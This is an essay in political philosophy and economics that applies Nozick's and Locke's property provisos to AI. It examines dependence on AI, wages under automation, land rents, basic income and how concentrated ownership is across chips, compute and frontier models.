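An owner who charges the traveller 10 has met the proviso, but the traveller still depends on him. He may want a favour tomorrow, and she has no other water. Layman (2015) argues in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property* that Locke would have objected to this dependence even if she lived well.

Layman does not think Locke held the proviso that Nozick took from him. Locke wrote that labour gives a person property "at least where" enough remains for others. Layman, following the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, takes this to mean that leaving enough is sufficient for a just claim but not necessary. On this reading, the only natural limit on taking things is that people must not let them go to waste. But Layman thinks a distribution can violate nobody's rights and still fail to preserve people, which is the purpose of Locke's natural law. He takes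 preservation to be both material, such as having food and shelter, and moral, meaning freedom from anyone's arbitrary power.

Once people began to use money, which doesn't spoil, they could build up large estates without wasting anything, until little land remained for others to claim. Most people then lived better than before, but only by working on terms set by a small class of owners. Locke thought people in extreme want had a right to charity, but Layman argues that this right still leaves employers with great power over workers. He imagines a worker, Jack, who can accept an employer's terms and afford a home, heating and childcare, or reject them and receive just enough to stay alive.

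Layman answers the objection that employers depend on workers too by citing Adam Smith, who observed that an employer could usually live for a year or two without workers, while many workers could not last a week without a job. Smith added that in the long run the employer might need the worker just as much. That might no longer be true if AI did most of the production, because an AI company's owners could need very little from people who could not live without the company's model.

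Nozick could accept all of this and still deny that anyone may interfere, since Layman agrees that the owners have violated no rights. Layman thinks the remedy has to be political. If one landowner, Jaqueline, divided her estate among her workers, the other owners would still set the terms for everyone else, and new estates could grow. He concludes that people have a duty to form a state that can redistribute property and protect them from arbitrary power. This reasoning fits many owners better than a single one. If one company held the only model people could use to make a living, they would depend on that company alone, and ending its sole control might do much more good than Jaqueline's gift.

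An enforceable limit would also help. If the traveller can go to a court that will make the owner sell at 10, she no longer depends on his good will for water, as she would if he charged 10 only out of kindness. But a court that enforced a price for AI would still leave many other decisions to the company, such as where to build data centres and what kinds of model to develop.

Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, considers whether the public should at least partly own AI companies so that it can share in these decisions. One of several reasons he examines is that the companies trained their models on text and images that humanity produced together, so they should share the benefits. But he thinks a basic income or a grant to every citizen might meet that obligation without changing who owns the companies.

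Furendal finds the case for collective ownership strongest where the companies' power threatens democratic institutions. Rich companies can lobby for weak laws, but they can also influence governments without lobbying. If capital can easily move abroad, a government may not dare to set the taxes its voters want. Sharing out the companies' profits would not remove this power, and Furendal adds that companies might become strong enough to undermine regulation too. So he suggests giving the public a role inside the companies, for example through seats on their boards or democratically controlled funds that hold their shares.

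The proviso doesn't cover this complaint, because its baseline measures only how well people live. A company could charge Hana 60, keep to its limit for every other customer and still frighten a parliament out of taxing it, without anyone falling below that baseline.

One difficulty with Furendal's argument is that a company powerful enough to defeat regulation might also defeat an attempt to change its ownership. That is a reason to act before any company becomes that powerful, but it doesn't show that owning shares is safer than regulating. Furendal also accepts that in an undemocratic state, a small political elite could abuse its ownership of industry. People who depended on one company for AI would then depend on one government instead. Another option he describes, a public AI service that sells access at a fixed price alongside private companies, seems less risky. If either the company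 or the government refused people access, they could turn to the other.

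## When people could come to need AI to live

The limits on what a sole owner may charge or refuse apply only if people need the thing and have no substitute. Hana's farm met that condition because the example assumed that the farm would fail without a model. Few people depend on AI that heavily in 2026. If every AI service closed tomorrow, many firms would lose time and money, but most people could still get food, heating and medicine.

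### Three ways of needing AI

People may need AI itself, for example if hospital staff could no longer read scans without a model. They may need goods that only AI makes, such as food from farms that no human knows how to run. Or they may need income that only the owners of AI receive, because nobody will pay much for human work. People could die if any of these needs went unmet, but the proviso treats them differently because it counts only the loss of a use that people would otherwise have had.

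The hospital's need for AI itself fits the first condition best. But the company that made the model can give the same answer as the drug researcher, at least until the time when others would have made such a model.

When people need food that AI produces, the essential resource is the food. They could also get it from another supplier, or grow it themselves if they had land, seed and the knowledge to use them. Hungry people therefore have a complaint under the proviso if someone's ownership keeps them off the land, whoever owns the AI model.

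Needing an income does not by itself give someone grounds for complaint. Nozick did not count losses to a competitor, and people who never owned shares in an AI company have not lost the use of them. But people with almost no income live close to the baseline, where a small further loss can matter.

### How a convenience becomes a necessity

Suppose Hana's farm earns 80 before she uses AI and 100 once a model plans her planting and spots diseases. If the service closed in the first year, she would go back to her old agronomist and lose 20. Five years later, the agronomist has retired without training a successor because too few farmers were paying for advice. Without the model, the farm would now earn only 50. Then the seed merchant and the grain buyers start dealing only with farm software. Hana can no longer buy seed or sell grain without a model, so losing it would cost her the whole 100.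 Her potential loss has grown because her alternatives have disappeared, even though the model is no more useful to her than it was in the first year.

Carvalho describes four ways human skills could decline like this. A student who reads that an AI programmer now beats 85% of human competitors has less reason to learn to code, so the next group of programmers is weaker and the same AI beats more of them. People who leave routine work to AI may also lose abilities that the work used to develop. Skills spread between classmates and colleagues, so when some people stop learning, others learn less from them. And where many adults have lost their jobs, children see fewer examples of steady working habits.

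Research on how people learn supports each of these links, but nobody has shown that together they cause a collapse. Carvalho presents them as part of a tail risk, and his account of the board game Go gives some evidence against a collapse. After a Google DeepMind program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human players studied its moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 a human beat a leading program by exploiting its weaknesses.

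Firms can become dependent faster than people lose skills. Carvalho points out that once a firm has cut its staff and rebuilt its operations around AI, AI companies could raise their prices and take most of what the firm had gained. The companies would have to raise prices together, since otherwise the firm could switch to a cheaper supplier.

This kind of dependence seems to weaken the maker's defence. The company can truthfully say that Hana would have had no model without it, but she would still have had the agronomist, the merchant and an income of 80. If the company cuts her off now, she ends up 80 worse off than if it had never existed.

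Even so, she probably has no complaint under Nozick's rule, because the company did not take the agronomist or the merchant from her. Farmers freely stopped paying for advice, and anyone may still open a seed shop. Similarly, a researcher's new drug might work so well that growers stop planting the herb people used before. If he then refuses to sell the drug, the sick are worse off than if he had never been born, but he isn't keeping them from the herb, and they can plant it again. It would be different if he had bought the only fields where the herb grows.

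A herb may grow back in a season, but training agronomists and rebuilding supply lines could take years, and people may starve before then. Nozick's rule seems to give them no claim on the company in the meantime. Friedman's version, which lets people in immediate danger use what they need to survive, would give them one.

### Needing AI to defend against AI

Attackers could make AI necessary even for people who would rather not use it. If criminals use AI to find flaws in software, the people who maintain that software may need AI to find the flaws first.

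A case in October 2026 came close to this. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that in early August the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to take over machines that run it. A small group worked on a repair in secret for about ten weeks, changing some 200 files and adding more than 10,000 lines of code. Details leaked on October 20, and the PHP project released the repair the next day. Many operators took their websites offline, but another article titled *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they did so as a precaution, so the shutdowns do not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

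The best evidence that AI made a difference comes from an engineer who had examined the same code before. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Mihail Kirov writes that his 2024 audit reported two problems in that part of PHP, one of which he recorded only as a crash. In 2026, three teams working separately built attacks from that flaw within the same six weeks. The code had not changed, but examining it took much less effort. Tolmo sells automated security tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

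It is less clear what the attackers used. OpenAI says that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). But Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the repair came out, which was also before the leak (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Attempts increased as the details spread (Booth, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, 2026), and mass activity began shortly after the repair came out (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). None of this establishes that the attackers needed AI. In December, Irei (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026) was still asking whether the response had been an overreaction.

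The case also shows that most people can defend themselves without their own AI model. Website owners needed the repair, which the PHP project gave away, while AI was useful mainly to the people looking for flaws and testing repairs. Arghire also reports that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. A better model for finding flaws does not help an owner who never installs the repairs. Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox*, similarly argues that dealing with a flaw after someone has found it is increasingly the harder problem.

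The first condition is met only if the software runs something people need to live, such as a water system, and its maintainers can't protect it without AI. The maintainers could be in that position if attackers had a capable model and they did not, which is a risk when governments or companies restrict the models best at finding flaws. But a single well-equipped team could protect everyone who installed its repairs.

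### Wages when AI can do all the work

People could come to need income for the more ordinary reason that AI does their jobs more cheaply. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of work. He assumes that each task takes a finite amount of compute, that the supply of compute grows without limit, and that markets are competitive, so no company has a monopoly.

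AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy, although people may keep some other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts. A worker then earns at most what it would cost to do the same work with compute. If the compute needed to replace a clerk for a day would otherwise produce goods worth 40, the clerk's daily wage cannot stay above 40.

As compute grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero, though wages need not fall. Suppose it would take 1 unit of compute to replace all human work. If the economy has 1 unit of compute, labour can receive at most half of all income. If it has 99 units, labour can receive at most 1%.

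Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose a thousand typical workers left to rebuild the old economy by themselves. They could produce as much as such workers did before AI. If that output were worth more than their wages in the AI economy, an efficient economy would already have them working that way, so their wages must be at least equal to its value. This is a good argument about workers as a group, but individual workers may still lose, and Restrepo expects pay to fall suddenly when AI takes over the last task that a group of workers could do.

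Restrepo also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the thousand workers also need land and electricity, they have to compete with the AI economy for them, and he accepts that his reasoning then no longer holds. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined total of wages and returns on land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources just as they own their labour. But if rents rise by more than wages fall, that total goes up while a household that owns no land gains nothing.

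Workers fare better under other assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that moving around and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computation than mathematics. If automating essential physical work takes too much compute, people keep doing it for a long time and labour keeps a positive share of income. If such work is impossible to automate, or compute stops growing, labour could keep that share indefinitely.

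### What happens to land

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a race between automation, which replaces workers, and investment, which makes the remaining workers more valuable. It ranks tasks by difficulty, measured by how much compute each one takes. If difficulty has an upper limit, AI eventually does every task, and wages collapse to what a machine earns for the same work. In a simulation of full automation within 20 years, output eventually grows by 18% a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If there are always enough tasks too difficult to automate, wages can rise forever.

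That last result no longer holds when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. The limited supply then constrains investment, and automation eventually outpaces investment, however many difficult tasks remain. In a simulation where the fixed resource receives 10% of all income, wages peak after about ten years.

Once workers and machines can replace each other, the model has a simple formula for how much land a wage can rent. Let K be the amount of capital (including robots and compute), L the amount of labour and M the amount of land. Let α be the share of income that goes to capital and labour, so that land gets 1 − α. If w is the wage and r is the rent on a unit of land, then:

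> w / r = [α / (1 − α)] × M / (K + L)

If capital and labour together grow tenfold while the amount of land stays the same, a day's wage rents a tenth as much land as before. General technical progress does not change this, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. Without such progress, and with land receiving 10% of income, the wage falls by about 21% while the rent rises almost eightfold.

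These exact numbers depend on land always receiving the same share of income. If machines could replace land more easily, for example by growing food in stacked trays, rents would rise less. Korinek and Suh treat chips and chip factories differently from land because companies can build more of them. They expect compute to earn very high returns at first, perhaps for a long time, but eventually to earn no more than other capital.

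Carvalho describes, without a formal model, how the same people could come to own both land and AI. If governments back AI companies for national security reasons, the companies can borrow more cheaply than other firms and may use the money to buy land, energy supplies and chip manufacturers. He cites Amazon's $650 million purchase of a nuclear-powered data centre in Pennsylvania as an early example.

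Workers' current share of income is very far from the levels in these scenarios. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with workers receiving 66% of all income. Carvalho reports that the share going to American workers has fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression, but it is still far from zero.

Carvalho also notes that no earlier wave of automation ended in mass unemployment, because each one created new tasks for people. He thinks AI could be different. Earlier workers who lost manual jobs could move to jobs that needed more thought, but AI may leave few of those jobs.

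### A household that can no longer afford land

To see how the proviso would apply in a more extreme economy, suppose Ruth and Sami earn 40 between them. They pay 4 for a plot of land and enough energy to grow food and keep warm, which is all they need to subsist. If land were open to everyone, they could reach this standard of living by their own work without paying, so we can take it as their baseline.

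AI then does their jobs more cheaply and their wage falls to 5. Data centres, robot factories and solar farms compete for the same land and energy, and the price trebles. The numbers are invented:

| Situation | Wage | Cost of land and energy | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Only the wage falls | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Only the price trebles | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Both happen | 5 | 12 | −7 |

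Ruth and Sami lose far more from the fall in the wage (35) than from the rise in the price (8). Yet Nozick excludes the loss of 35, because they lost it to a competitor. The loss of 8 is different because they could live on the land if nobody kept them off it. They now fall below the baseline because they can't pay the people who keep them off.

The breach, if there is one, lies mainly in the ownership of land and energy, not of models. If the AI company published its weights, Ruth and Sami could download the model, but they would still have 5 and need 12, and running the model would take more energy. Cheaper AI might even reduce their wage further, since on Restrepo's account wages depend on what it costs to replace people with compute. But if land and energy sources were open to everyone, Ruth and Sami could subsist even without a wage.

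Control of models could still matter if the company refused Ruth and Sami a model that had become necessary to farm the plot, or if it owned the land as well. If one AI company had bought all the land and energy within their reach, it would be in the position of the man with the last water hole, and making an excellent model would not excuse it.

More probably, thousands of separate owners would each charge the market price for land. None would hold the total supply, and they would have no agreement with each other, so Nozick's second condition seems not to be met. On Milburn's reading, all their holdings would be unjust until someone made up the missing 7. Nozick's reply to Fourier gives this reading some support, because he did not say people must identify a single monopolist before claiming compensation.

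### Could cheap goods keep everyone above the baseline?

The example assumes that Ruth and Sami still need the same amount of land and energy, but AI might greatly reduce it. If better crops, insulation and solar panels cut that amount to a fraction q of what it was, the cost would be 12q. They could afford it on a wage of 5 as long as:

> 12q ≤ 5

So q would have to be at most about 0.42, meaning AI would have to cut the land and energy they need by at least 58%. That seems plausible in an economy where machines do nearly all the research. Everything else they buy might cost almost nothing, so they could live better on 5 than they once did on 40.

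The baseline may also be lower than the example assumes. Ruth and Sami could live on open land if few others used it. If millions of unemployed households moved there too, the land might not feed them all, and the owners could argue that private property had left nobody worse off.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives another reason for optimism. Wages may fall once machines can do everything people do, but total output would rise so fast that a small part of it could cover workers' losses. If the economy produced 600 for every household, the 7 that Ruth and Sami are missing would be a little over 1% of that.

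This makes a strong case that an economy run by AI could keep everyone above so low a baseline. But whether the proviso is met depends on what people actually receive. Carvalho warns that owners who no longer need workers would have less reason to support welfare payments. Rich families might even have robots make what they want, instead of selling goods to earn the money for it, and then they would not need customers either. Cheap goods would not help Ruth and Sami if nobody sold them any, or if all their money went on land.

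### Basic income as compensation

In *Оговорка Нозика и базовый доход* ("Nozick's Proviso and Basic Income", 2025), the Russian philosopher Konstantin Morozov argues that Nozick's own rule requires redistribution. He tries to show that anyone who accepts Nozick's theory should also accept a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whatever they earn and whether or not they work. He does not argue that the theory is true.

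Morozov imagines Adam, Eve and Lilly living in a garden where most of the food comes from one apple tree. While Eve and Lilly are busy, Adam picks all the apples and bakes a pie. He tells them that the chance to buy a slice compensates them, because the pie is tastier and more filling than apples, but they have no money. He thinks Nozick makes the same mistake as Adam when he counts goods for sale on the market as compensation.

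This is unfair to Nozick if he meant that people must really end up no worse off, since Eve and Lilly are hungrier than before. But it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the existence of cheap AI-made goods is enough, because Ruth and Sami are compensated only if they can get the goods.

Morozov also reports that Brian Powell doubts the poorest people alive today are better off than hunter-gatherers were. The proviso covers everyone in the world, so the people to compare with hunter-gatherers are the poorest in the poorest countries, not the poor in rich ones. Powell adds that there is no good way to compare lives with such different goods, except perhaps by asking whether people would swap. If he is right, some people may already be below the baseline, even without job losses from AI.

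Vallentyne and Matt Zwolinski offer different arguments from compensation to a basic income. Vallentyne argues that each appropriation of a natural resource leaves others with less freedom to use it, so nearly everyone is owed something by someone. The state can tax the owners and pay everybody the smallest amount that anyone is owed. Zwolinski judges the property system as a whole and thinks only the poor are owed anything, because others can buy what the system produces. But the state is bad at identifying who has lost out, so he would pay everyone to avoid missing people with a valid claim.

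Vallentyne's route needs a stricter rule than Nozick's, because merely losing the chance to appropriate something does not violate Nozick's rule. Zwolinski's route is closer to Nozick's view, but it depends on whether checking who qualifies for payment is worthwhile. If only a few households were in Ruth and Sami's position, paying 7 to each of them would cost far less than paying everyone, but if AI had pushed most wages down to 5, checking would save little.

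Steven Daskal would pay compensation only to people who work, look for work or cannot work. Morozov objects that landowners collect rent without working for it, so it is unfair to demand work from the people they shut out. An AI economy would make Daskal's condition even harder to defend, because people could spend their lives looking for jobs that machines do better.

Restrepo also suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. The proviso better supports sharing the returns on land itself, which nobody made. Morozov notes that a tax on natural resources alone might raise little in a modern economy, where they produce only a small part of income. But in Korinek and Suh's model, the rent on land grows in step with output. If land received 10% of an output of 600 per household, its rent would be 60, and a tax of about 12% on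 that rent would pay every household the 7 that Ruth and Sami lack.

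## Who controls chips, computing power and frontier models

A tax on land could give Ruth and Sami the 7 they lack, no matter how many companies sell AI. But the number of suppliers matters to anyone who needs AI itself, as Hana does once her agronomist has retired. A large market share does not meet Nozick's second condition, total supply, because a man who owns nine of ten springs can't stop anyone from drinking at the tenth.

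The number of suppliers varies greatly along the supply chain from lithography machines to AI models. To judge each stage, we also need to know what customers could use instead and how long a new supplier would take to appear.

### Lithography machines

ASML has 100% of the market for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, according to Gizmodo. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* says the most advanced AI systems exist because of this technology.

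*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of how long a rival to ASML would take to make EUV machines. It concludes that China, which cannot import the machines, is most likely to produce its own on a commercial scale in the late 2030s. The forecast uses ASML's history as a guide. ASML had early EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin commercial production with EUV until 2019. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

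Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. The analyst Dylan Patel expects China to have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, but Low and colleagues point out that ASML's own machines were pre-commercial for thirteen years.

Prototypes are therefore weak evidence of when a rival will be ready. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex has unveiled an EUV light source and promises to commercialise it within three to five years. But the light source is only one part of a machine, its performance falls far short of what chip factories need, and experts doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. According to AIChief, the US start-up Substrate has raised more than $100 million on the claim that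 it can build a rival machine.

Chipmakers without EUV machines could still make AI chips, though worse ones, using older machines that work with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, can make chips down to the 7-nanometre (7 nm) generation. Smaller numbers mean newer chips, and TSMC now makes 2 nm ones. But ASML also has 98.7% of the market for immersion machines. Chinese toolmakers are aiming for five DUV machines a year, while ASML makes 130 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). A chipmaker that ASML refused to supply would therefore have trouble buying even the older machines.

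ASML comes closer to holding a total supply than any other company in the chain. But it built its machines, so it can use the same defense as the drug researcher, and for much longer than a model company can. If a rival would have sold EUV machines by 2038, Nozick's patent rule would give ASML about 19 years from 2019, compared with about four months for a company with a typical lead over open-weight models. ASML's real figure could be higher, because Chinese firms can learn from its technical choices. It could also be lower, because a rival free to buy from ASML's suppliers would have an easier task than a Chinese firm.

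### Chip factories

Foundries make chips that other companies design. TSMC had a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and the Chinese company SMIC third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of chips, including those for phones and laptops, so TSMC's share of AI chips could be quite different.

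Samsung also makes advanced chips, so TSMC does not have the total supply. But Samsung's foundry had quarterly revenue of only $3.26 billion, compared with TSMC's $40.2 billion (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). Even if Samsung gave up all its other customers, it could replace only about 8% of TSMC's output by value.

SMIC gives some idea of how long it takes to catch up with TSMC. Low and colleagues report that China's most advanced production is still at 7 nm, a generation TSMC reached in 2018, so China is about eight years behind. Much of that delay comes from China's lack of EUV machines. A new company that could buy them might catch up sooner, though it would still need years to build a factory and learn to run it well.

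### AI chips

Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* ("Nvidia's Moat Under Siege", 2026). Nvidia sells its best chips for about $30,000 each at a profit margin of 75%, roughly 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that the company's dominance is spreading from training AI models to running them (inference).

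Nvidia's share of the chips already in use must be lower than 90%. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google's own chips, called TPUs, had as much computing power as almost 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world total was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so TPUs made up nearly a fifth and Nvidia could not have had much more than four fifths. The 90% figure probably leaves out chips that companies design for themselves.

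Those chips are becoming an alternative for other buyers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in the last week of October OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them. Anthropic disclosed about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs in its filing for a stock-market listing. Nvidia's older rival AMD more than doubled its data-centre revenue in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter. Huxiu counts about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs.

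Google and Amazon began selling their chips to others quickly, but they had already developed them for their own use. A company starting from nothing would take longer, and it would still need a factory to make its chips. 蘇 reports that orders for GPUs and custom AI chips kept TSMC's 3 nm and 5/4 nm lines full in the second quarter of 2026. If every new designer has to wait for the same production lines, new designs will not increase the supply of chips by much.

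A customer that Nvidia refuses could therefore turn to AMD or Google, if they had chips to spare. Nvidia has great market power but doesn't control the total supply.

### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI compute. It first uses company accounts, analysts' research and news reports to estimate how many data-centre chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have produced, then divides those chips among their owners. Rented chips count as the cloud company's, not the customer's.

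To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's maximum calculations per second by an H100's. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs its model with a wide range of plausible values and reports the median result.

Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the tracked compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the largest share, about a quarter, and Meta had about a tenth. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

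The conversion is approximate, because chips with the same rated speed can differ in memory and software. The figures also include chips that nobody has installed yet, and omit the relatively few that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Google's estimated share is a quarter, and these errors are far too small for its true share to be the whole supply.

A new cloud company's start date depends mainly on when it can get chips, buildings and electricity, because installation is quick. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave said that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was taking only weeks.

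### Who uses it

The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them to develop models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
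| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 31% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. But some of those chips were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes in its main scenario a three-month delay between sale and use, which leaves about 16 million in operation. The five developers would then have used 38% of the running chips. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been running, and the developers' share would have been 51%.

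The rest of the world's AI compute has many other uses. Meta and Google use much of theirs to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Other chips run open-weight models or serve customers in biology, robotics and video.

The leading developers' share may grow. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years would be:

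> share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

That gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration and notes that such growth may not last, because AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic used 84% of the world's compute, they would still depend on the companies that own it. For example, SpaceX, which develops the rival model Grok, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. If SpaceX later refused to renew the contract, some of Anthropic's customers could lose access to its models even though Anthropic wanted to keep serving them.

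### Frontier models

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant model builders. They report that companies building applications paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. Nearly all the AI start-ups in the summer 2025 group of one well-known training programme depended on these three suppliers.

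A supplier can harm such a start-up by refusing access. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to forbid model companies from discriminating unfairly against customers who compete with them. The proviso would not support a complaint from Windsurf, because Anthropic had made Claude, other companies sold similar models, and nobody's survival depended on Windsurf.

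New suppliers appear faster at this layer than at most others, as the four-month lag of open-weight models suggests. In 2017 Google had money, data centres and the newly invented transformer, the design behind today's language models. But two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, later overtook it.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some scholars expect this competition to end. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of answering Q requests, that means:

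> C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that training an AI model is very expensive however many people use it, while answering one more request is cheap. The developer of a popular model also collects more data from users, which can improve the model and attract still more users. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra make a broadly similar argument.

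The fullest reply is Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), which argues first that training costs are small compared with the market. In its rough example, a company spends $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it, and earns more than $10 billion. If two companies shared the same customers, the second training run would raise total spending from $6 billion to $7 billion, which the revenue would still cover.

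That example probably understates the fixed costs, because a company has to pay for research as well as training. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training, according to Epoch AI, and it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute. If the money was divided the same way, about $8 billion went to costs that did not depend on the number of users. A second company that matched this research and training and took half the customers would raise the combined spending on compute from $16 billion to $24 billion. OpenAI's expected revenue that year was only about $13 billion.

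Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly to heavy investment in research and growth. Some of that research is for future models, so it is not a cost of serving today's customers. But a company that stopped doing research would soon have an outdated model, so I think at least part of this spending should be counted.

Second, they argue that followers can spend far less than the leader. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million.

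Critics object that the $5 million figure excludes the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research costs too, and that others can now repeat what DeepSeek did. They add that each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute. A follower who spends far less may therefore be only slightly behind.

Goldstein and Salib also think the argument about user data is out of date. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Engineers can build virtual environments for this without collecting user data. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again for jobs such as an electrician's, where a model may have to learn in the real world. Direct training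 on user feedback, which Interconnects expects closed labs to exploit, could also make user data matter again.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that a little market power may be useful. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but can still profit from success. A company with a few months' lead can charge more until its rivals catch up. Goldstein and Salib therefore suggest that governments leave the structure of the model market alone for now. Part of their evidence that the market is competitive is that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for the better GPT-5 about eight months later.

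This argument is in tension with their claim about fast followers. They describe a possible future in which four AI companies each earn $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% as profit, because competition holds prices close to the cost of running the models. At such prices, no company could recover much of what it spent on training and research. If followers catch up in a few weeks, the leader has only those weeks to earn the money back. Fast following could therefore drive companies out of frontier development, although people would still have the models already published.

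### What each side needs to be true

The case for a natural monopoly depends on customers needing the best model. If Hana's farm can manage with a six-month-old model, companies can supply it without paying to reach the frontier. The case is also weaker if customers see real differences between models. Someone who prefers Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics may keep paying for both, even if one company could serve everyone more cheaply.

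Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on other AI developers still being able to follow the leaders cheaply. Following would become harder if these developers could not get enough chips, or if the leaders kept more of their methods secret. The biggest threat to the argument may be AI that speeds up its maker's own research, because a better model would then help the leader build the next one.

A simple model shows what this depends on. Let G be the gap between the leader and its followers, measured in points on a test. Suppose that each month the leader's better AI widens the gap by a fraction *k*, and followers close a fraction *f* by learning from the leader. Then:

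> monthly change in the gap = (*k* − *f*) × G

If the gap is 8 points, *k* is 10% and *f* is 5%, the gap grows to about 14 points in a year. If we swap the two percentages, it shrinks to about 4. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that faster research at the leading company produces a monopoly only if the company gains more from its model than its followers can learn or copy.

Selling a frontier model helps competitors that are behind, because they can use it in their own research or distill it. A company that kept its best model to itself would avoid this, and might then have the total supply of some new ability without selling it to anyone.

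A natural monopoly does not necessarily breach the proviso. Suppose a village has one well because a second would cost more to dig than it could earn. The owner has no competitors, but he isn't stopping anyone from digging. An AI company would be in the same position if rivals stayed away only because they expected to lose money. Its position would be different if it owned the only sites where rivals could build.

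### When a few owners count as one

A person refused by one of four competing AI companies can usually go to another, so no company controls the total supply. But the person can switch only if another company has room for a new customer. If three of the four springs in a valley give only enough water for the people already using them, a newcomer depends entirely on the fourth.

We can extend Nozick's condition to cover limited capacity. Let S be the total supply, *s* the part that one owner controls, and E the amount people need in order to live. The owner is indispensable to somebody if:

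> S − *s* < E

Suppose the world's compute is 100 units and Google owns 25. If essential uses took 60 units, the other owners could cover them with their 75. If essential uses took 80, the other owners would be 5 short, and the people who needed those 5 units could get them only from Google. For those people, Google would be like the owner of the last water hole, although it owned only a quarter of the supply.

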